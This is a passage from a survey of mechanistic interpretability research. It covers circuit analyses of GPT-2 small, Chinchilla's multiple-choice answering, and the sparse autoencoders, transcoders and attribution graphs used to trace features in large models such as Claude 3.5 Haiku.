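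The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. Path patching from each head to the final scores identified three heads that pushed the scores strongly towards "Mary". These "name mover" heads attend to Mary's name and copy it. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed other names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

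The next step was to explain why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The researchers repeated the path patching, this time targeting the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends. That led to four more heads, and another step back led to the heads that detect the repeated name. In rough order of information flow, the full circuit is:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
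|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | signal the same repeat by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
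| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names when the name movers are knocked out |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The signal from these heads turned out to concern John's position more than his name. Wang and colleagues replaced it with signals from sentences in which the position, the name or both pointed the other way, and found that

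logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now favoured "John".

The circuit did less well on harder tests of whether it was complete. Run alone, it achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. But a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can closely match the full model's logit difference and still leave out heads that the model uses. The researchers therefore knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model to see whether the two got worse by the same amount. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But the researchers also searched for the worst set, and found one where the two differed by 3.09, almost as much as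 the full model's original logit difference.

They also used the circuit to design inputs that would mislead the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%, while adding a sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these inputs without the circuit.

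Researchers still use the task as a test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with those it gets wrong.

### Greater-than and modular addition

The circuit for names leaves out the MLP blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes another circuit in the same model, and this one relies mainly on MLP blocks. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to endings above 32. For the corrupted input, the researchers changed the starting year to 1701.

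The circuit found by path patching consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the last position, and the MLP blocks then raise the scores of later years. Performance was the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%. When only the circuit's connections carried the real starting year, it scored 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's score. When everything except the circuit received the real year, the score fell to −36.6%.

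The most complete explanation of the period was for a much smaller model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 0.23 million parameters to add numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. They found that it adds by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding turns each input *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
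2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two inputs using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

The model does this for five values of w and adds the results. The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. This formula explained 95% of the variation in the model's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats this kind of model as the most complete demonstration of using a known mechanism to track what a network learns during training.

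### Work on models above a billion parameters

Some early work did reach larger models, but it explained less about them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They hypothesized that these heads produce most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at predicting a text as it sees more of it. They measured in-context learning as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this fall jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, during the same period that induction heads appeared. When they changed the architecture so that even one-layer models could form such heads, in-context learning improved in those models too.

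In small models without MLP blocks, knocking out the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers didn't run that test on their full-scale models, where they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported knocking out induction heads while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. One with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else was contributing at that size.

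Causal tracing is a way to find where a model retrieves a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", then repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored to its value from the original run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of MLP blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

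From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts, and they supported the claim by editing one block's weights so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. But successful edits turned out to be weak evidence of where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but it doesn't show how the MLP blocks turn "Space Needle" into "Seattle".

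Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, came closer to describing an algorithm in a large model. They asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if a price fell between two amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then wrote four algorithms that would solve the task. One checks the price against both limits, and another measures its distance from the midpoint.

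The researchers tested each algorithm with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the model's activation vector so that a block of the rotated coordinates represents one variable, such as "the price is above the lower limit". They then swapped that block between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as it should under the algorithm. The best scores for the two algorithms based on checking limits were 90% and 86%. The other two reached 70% and 72%, not far above the roughly 60% they scored with a random rotation.

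A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers might find a match in almost any model. In a model with random weights, the method reached scores of up to 69%, but these fell to zero when the prompts changed. Alpaca's results held up with new price limits, irrelevant added text and "True" or "False" as the answers. This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the comparison with each limit. But the method doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks make the comparison, and it can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of. In that respect, the method has as much in common with probing as with the circuit work on GPT-2 small.

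The record up to the end of 2023 is:

| Study | Date | Model size (parameters) | What the researchers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | 2020 | about 7 million (images) | connections between image features |
| Elhage and colleagues | December 2021 | one or two layers, no MLP blocks | paths through the weights |
| Meng and colleagues | February 2022 | 1.5 billion | where facts affect the output |
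| Olsson and colleagues | March 2022 | up to 13 billion | one type of head |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2022 | 117 million | a circuit of 26 heads |
| Nanda and colleagues | January 2023 | 0.23 million | a full algorithm |
| Hanna and colleagues | May 2023 | 117 million | a circuit of heads and MLP blocks |
| Wu and colleagues | May 2023 | 7 billion | variables in a proposed algorithm |

No study in the table connects a behaviour's components step by step in a language model larger than GPT-2 small. The notable exception from the period is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

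### Are small models enough?

Researchers had both practical and scientific reasons for using small models. Hanna and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as ideal for detailed study with methods that can require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms, where detailed findings in one species turn out to matter for others. Elhage and colleagues likewise hoped to find simple patterns in toy models that would reappear in large ones. If findings do carry over in this way, the models' small size is less of a limitation than it looks.

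Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested the argument more thoroughly in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in the open Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, including the ones with names and years, and an automated method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

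For the task with names, the main steps carried over. Name mover and S-inhibition heads appeared in every model from 160 million parameters up, and each step's measured importance was generally above 50%. But the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate token heads that the larger ones used, and heads similar to GPT-2 small's negative name movers helped the Pythia models find the right answer instead of hindering them. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Within a single model, heads lost their roles during training and others took over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

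So a small model can be a good guide to the algorithm that a larger one uses, but not to the parts involved. Anyone who wants to change or monitor the larger model would still have to find those parts. Tigges and colleagues left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of this search because it would have taken too much computing power, though they mention that Prakash and colleagues had already studied circuits in fine-tuned models with 7 billion.

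The choice of tasks also limits the study's conclusions. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest Pythia model performed about equally well on them. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. Many of the abilities that make large models worth studying involve such harder tasks, and researchers can't find the circuits for those abilities in small models that lack them.

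## What happened when circuit analysis was tried on a 70-billion-parameter model?

In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It came out three months before the first papers that probed Llama 2 70B. The standard circuit analysis tools worked, but the team explained only the last few steps of the behaviour, and that explanation turned out to be partly wrong.

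The team wanted to test a larger model and to fix another weakness of earlier circuit work. Researchers had usually shown which parts of a model matter and how information flows between them, but had not described that information well enough to predict how the circuit would behave on new kinds of input.

### Why the task needed a large model

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. The researchers used six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well. One sociology question asks when Marx thought religion would disappear. The prompt lists four options, labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a single letter.

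To answer, the model has to work out that the option about a socialist revolution is right, and then output "C", that option's letter. The team studied only the second part, turning a known answer into a letter. Smaller models in the Chinchilla family couldn't do it:

| Parameters | Correct when scored by letter | Correct when scored by the option's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
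| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model did a little better when it didn't have to answer with a letter. The researchers also wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word. Again, only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones assigned their probability to the four letters, but spread it evenly.

In this family, therefore, the behaviour could only be studied at 70 billion parameters. The researchers suspected that this was because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Results from later models support this explanation. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 could do the task. They also tested copies of Olmo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved during training,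 on questions whose prompts already contain the answer. Olmo's accuracy rose from near chance to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 5,200 components. The team began with logit attribution at the last token. This is cheap even in a large model, because a single run gives the direct contribution of every component at once. For each component, they calculated how much it raised the right letter above the average of the four:

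net effect on C = u_C · h − ¼(u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D) · h

Here u and h mean the same as in the formula for "Mary" and "John", with h rescaled by the final normalisation. If a head adds 2 to the score of "C" and 0.4 to each of the other three letters, the average is 0.8 and the net effect is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. A component that raises all four letters equally has a net effect of zero, so this measure leaves out the parts of the model that detect that the answer should be a letter.

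Averaged over 128 questions, a few components had moderately large effects, followed by a long tail of small ones. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. (The total excludes components that consistently lowered the right letter's score.)

The team then tested all 45 components together by activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on one question while inserting the outputs these components had produced on a second question with a different correct letter. If the components carry the answer, the model should give the second question's letter. It mostly did, recovering most of its normal accuracy on that question.

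This test is easier to pass than it may sound, because the 45 outputs inserted into Chinchilla already contained the results of everything that earlier layers had done. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, was run alone and had to compute the answer from the prompt. The Chinchilla test shows that the answer passes through these components on its way to the output, but not how it reached them.

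### How the letter gets chosen

The team next looked at where the 32 heads attend, weighting each position by the size of the vector that the head would copy from it. They sorted most of the heads into four groups, though the boundaries weren't sharp:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right option.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever option is right.
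- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen a signal that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP blocks were specialised too. A block might help a lot when the answer was one or two particular letters, but have little effect or even do some harm when it was another letter. So Chinchilla seems to do this task partly through a general procedure and partly through a collection of special cases.

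The correct letter heads looked most like the general procedure, so the researchers concentrated on them. These heads attend to the letter "C", not to the text after it about a socialist revolution. Information in a transformer only flows forwards, so the position of "C" can't contain anything about that text. The researchers concluded that the model had probably identified the right option already, and that the heads were just looking up its letter. They couldn't fully exclude the possibility that each letter's position records whether an earlier option was right.

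To find out how the heads know where to look, the team used path patching to work one step back. The strongest input came from head 18 in layer 24. Along with two other heads, it attends from the last token to the end of the right option's text. The team called these "content gatherers". The proposed sequence for the sociology question is:

1. Content gatherers attend to the end of the text about a socialist revolution and bring information about that option to the last token.
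2. Correct letter heads use this information to attend to "C".
3. They copy "C" to the output, possibly with help from the amplification heads.

The third step works only if the letter's identity is present at the position a head attends to. The researchers traced this information to many MLP blocks, mostly after layer 15. Different correct letter heads relied on different blocks, so the researchers had no single group of blocks to add to the diagram.

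### Compressing the heads to three dimensions

The team then asked what information passes between the steps. An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at each earlier one, and attends most where the dot product q · k is largest. What it copies from there is a third vector, the value. The researchers split each query and key into its average over 1,024 questions (q̄ and k̄) and the remainder (q′ and k′):

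q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't affect which one the head attends to most. In practice, only the last term held significant information about the right answer. The query therefore changes from question to question to match a particular letter's key, which rules out a simpler scheme in which the right letter carries a mark and the heads use the same query every time to find it.

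The researchers used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions. These captured about 65 to 80% of the variation, and a separate three dimensions captured 80 to 90% of the variation in values. The compressed heads worked as well on the MMLU questions as the originals. In the head with the largest direct effect, head 62 in layer 40, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching corner but were more spread out, perhaps because the model's answers were sometimes uncertain.

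This is a large simplification, since each head can copy up to 128 dimensions. But it doesn't show which feature the heads use to tell the four letters apart. Any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so a head using any feature that distinguishes the letters could give the same result. The team had to change the labels to learn which feature Chinchilla uses.

### Where the explanation fails

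The researchers guessed that the three dimensions stand for "Nth item in a list". If so, the query for the sociology question means "find the third item", and it should work whatever that item's label is. They wrote this as a few lines of pseudocode that get each item's number, find the one that matches the right answer, and raise the score of the token there.

Some tests supported this. Removing the prompt's introductory sentence, or replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, made no significant difference. The feature also can't simply be a token's distance from the start of the prompt, because the patched questions had different lengths.

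But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the probability of the right letter. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but extended less far along them. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a mixture of a general feature for position in a list and a narrower one tied to the letters A to D. So they expect that their pseudocode wouldn't reliably predict what the heads do on odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

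Smaller models are similarly untidy with unfamiliar labels. When Wiegreffe and colleagues used labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right labels only in later layers.

In Chinchilla, the direct effects of individual components, measured by logit attribution, also only loosely matched their total effects, measured by patching. A small direct effect and a large total effect make sense for head 18 in layer 24, because it works through the correct letter heads. But the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one of them was head 62 in layer 40, the team's main example of a correct letter head. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They also couldn't explain why almost every one of the 45 components had a negative total effect when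 the right answer was B. They had considered using total effects to remove false positives from the list of 45, but decided against it because the results were so confusing.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a second DeepMind paper from the same month with several of the same researchers, offers a partial explanation. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family while it recalled facts. Later attention layers often compensated in part. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network,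 but this model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout.

If the 70-billion-parameter model reacts in the same way, patching one component would understate its importance, and patching all 45 at once would leave fewer parts to compensate. That fits the low total effects of the top two components and the success of the joint patch. This explanation doesn't account for the results for B, and nobody has shown that the larger model reacts the same way on this task.

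The study also leaves out most of what happens before the last token. The team didn't work out how the model retrieves the relevant knowledge, how it condenses each option's text into one position, or how the content gatherers recognise the right option. They treated each MLP block as a single unit without looking at its neurons. They found largely the same components at work on their knowledge-free questions, but didn't test what these components do in ordinary text.

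Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used linear probes to study some of the earlier steps in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Right after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the signal at that point followed the option's position, while the signal just before the answer followed its letter. This supports the idea that models choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards. An analysis centred on the last token, like the one done on Chinchilla, could therefore miss the choice itself.

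### What the researchers and their readers made of it

Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as promising but noisy and sometimes contradictory. They think the standard techniques carry over to very large models, but that there has been more progress on tracing how information flows than on understanding what the information is. They also stress how much manual work the analysis took and call for more automation.

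Neel Nanda, a co-author but not one of the main contributors, wrote when posting the paper to the LessWrong forum that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", though the project was a "massive infra pain" and a "many month manual slog". Nanda guessed that features are about equally messy in models of every size. If so, researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments are much faster. The project left Nanda "mildly more optimistic" about doing that.

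One reader asked whether the features would become cleaner if the model trained for longer. A reply suggested that the messiness is inherent, because a model can use "third item", "labelled C" and "comes after two wrong answers" all at once, and nothing in training pushes it towards one clean solution. Someone who had worked on the project thought longer training might or might not help. Some single letter heads might be unfinished correct letter heads, which further training would improve. But if the second option in the training data is always labelled B, training won't push the model to separate "second" from "B", however long it lasts. The results with random letters fit this account well, though testing it properly would require training a model on shuffled labels.

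Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the DeepMind study covered one task in one closed model. In later work on the question, they and Wong's team both used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which by then could match answers to letters.

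## What did replacement models change?

The DeepMind team that studied Chinchilla treated each MLP block as a single unit, so they could tell which blocks mattered but not what happened inside them. The next smaller unit is the neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can't tell which of the four is present just from seeing that this neuron is active.

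Researchers responded by training replacement networks with units that are easier to interpret, and studying those units instead. By March 2025 they had used this method to analyze circuits in a commercial model. But the circuits they find this way are primarily the replacement's, so they have to check them against the original model.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that were given five features to store in only two dimensions. When most features were present in most inputs, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, with some interference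 between them.

A network can represent three features in two dimensions if the features seldom occur together. Suppose their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the network reads each feature by taking a dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads about 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vectors cancel out and every reading is 0. This scheme also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because the first number in the vector changes whichever feature is present.

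Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried training models without superposition as a remedy, but gave this up because neurons can mix concepts even without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron to help it predict four equally common tokens, A to D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated tokens.

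### Sparse autoencoders: features without circuits

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, eᵢ is the direction that detects feature *i*, dᵢ is the direction (of length 1) that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b and cᵢ are constants learned in training. Training minimises

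‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is small when few features are active. Researchers don't have to name a concept in advance. They look afterwards at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what those texts have in common.

In October 2023, the same month that two teams published probes of Llama 2 70B, Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and closely studied one with 4,096 features.

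Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

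In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described a 16-million-feature autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept only the *k* most active features on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. With other changes to training, they reduced the share of unused features to 7%.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much information the autoencoder's reconstruction loses. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They also found that larger language models need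 larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

These autoencoders brought bottom-up research to some of the strongest models of 2024, but they produce a list of directions at one layer, much like a huge set of probes that nobody had to label beforehand. To find a circuit, researchers also need to know how the features at one layer produce the features at later ones, and the MLP blocks make this difficult. An autoencoder feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. Its effect through the block therefore depends on what else is in the input, and a measurement on one prompt may not hold for the next.

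### Transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by changing what the second network learns to do. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP block and imitates the block's output, using a few active features at a time. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

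where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A feature *i* then contributes to a later feature *j* at the same token by

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor, fᵢ, is how active feature *i* is on this prompt. The second, the dot product, depends only on the weights, so it's the same on every prompt. If fᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature *i* adds 1.5 to the input of feature *j*.

The weights alone can also show what a feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each vocabulary token would activate one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small. The top five tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, most Polish.

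"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" describes transcoders trained for models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To check whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than autoencoder features, the researchers examined 50 of each without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

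### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that took circuit analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it. The record up to that point was:

| Date | Result | Model | Parameters |
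|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | features | one-layer transformer | very small (512 MLP neurons) |
| May 2024 | features | Claude 3 Sonnet | not public |
| June 2024 | features | GPT-4 | not public |
| 2024 | features and circuits | GPT-2 small and two Pythia models | up to 1.4 billion |
| March 2025 | features and circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public |

Researchers therefore found features in large models almost a year before they traced circuits of features in them. Haiku's parameter count isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is larger than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But it was a current product when the papers came out, so it counts as large if "large" means close to the strongest models available at the time.

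The method relies on cross-layer transcoders. In these, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer *l* is

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) f(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

where f(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and D(k→l) holds the vectors that they write at layer *l*. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on activity.

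The extra complexity helps because the same feature often recurs through many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the diagram much easier to read, but it could hide steps that the original model takes.

Swapping these features in for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, a copy of the model in which some parts are swapped for trained parts that are easier to interpret. The attention heads stay as they were. The reconstruction is imperfect and its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments for each prompt they study:

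1. They record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back as an "error node".
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

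Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation factors makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The amount that a head attends to each position normally changes non-linearly with the vectors, but once those amounts are fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, which is linear once that measure is fixed. Transcoder features have replaced the MLP neurons, which would otherwise be the remaining source of non-linearity. So there are only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers between the output of one feature and the input of the next.

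The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is then

edge(s→t) = f_s × Σ d_s(l)ᵀ J(l) e_t

where f_s is the activation of *s*, d_s(l) is the vector that *s* writes at layer *l*, and e_t is the direction that *t* reads. J(l) is the combined effect of every frozen route from layer *l* to *t*, whether it goes through attention heads or straight along the residual stream. The sum runs over the layers from *s* up to the one before *t*.

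The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.5. If its activation threshold is 2, it would switch off without the Texas feature, because its input would fall to 1.5.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to one and put them in a matrix M. The total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

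M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. Finally, they label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones together.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

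In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming group both feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in Haiku itself. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but left the capital-naming features largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

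For the most persuasive test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with features for California and Sacramento. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features shouldn't have produced California's capital.

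Tests like these are closely related to steering, since they also add and subtract directions while the model runs. Researchers use the graph to choose which directions to change and to predict the effects. Some of the tests are weaker than they look because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

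A probe could also have tested for Texas if someone had thought to look for it. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools such as probes can test a hypothesis once researchers have one. They think finding the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and some of their other case studies support this.

Haiku uses several parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One works out the last digit from a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", while others estimate the total. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the explanation is incomplete.

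The researchers also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Haiku wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

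Another case study concerned made-up answers. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when Haiku acts as an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing these features could make the model behave as if it had information it lacked.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

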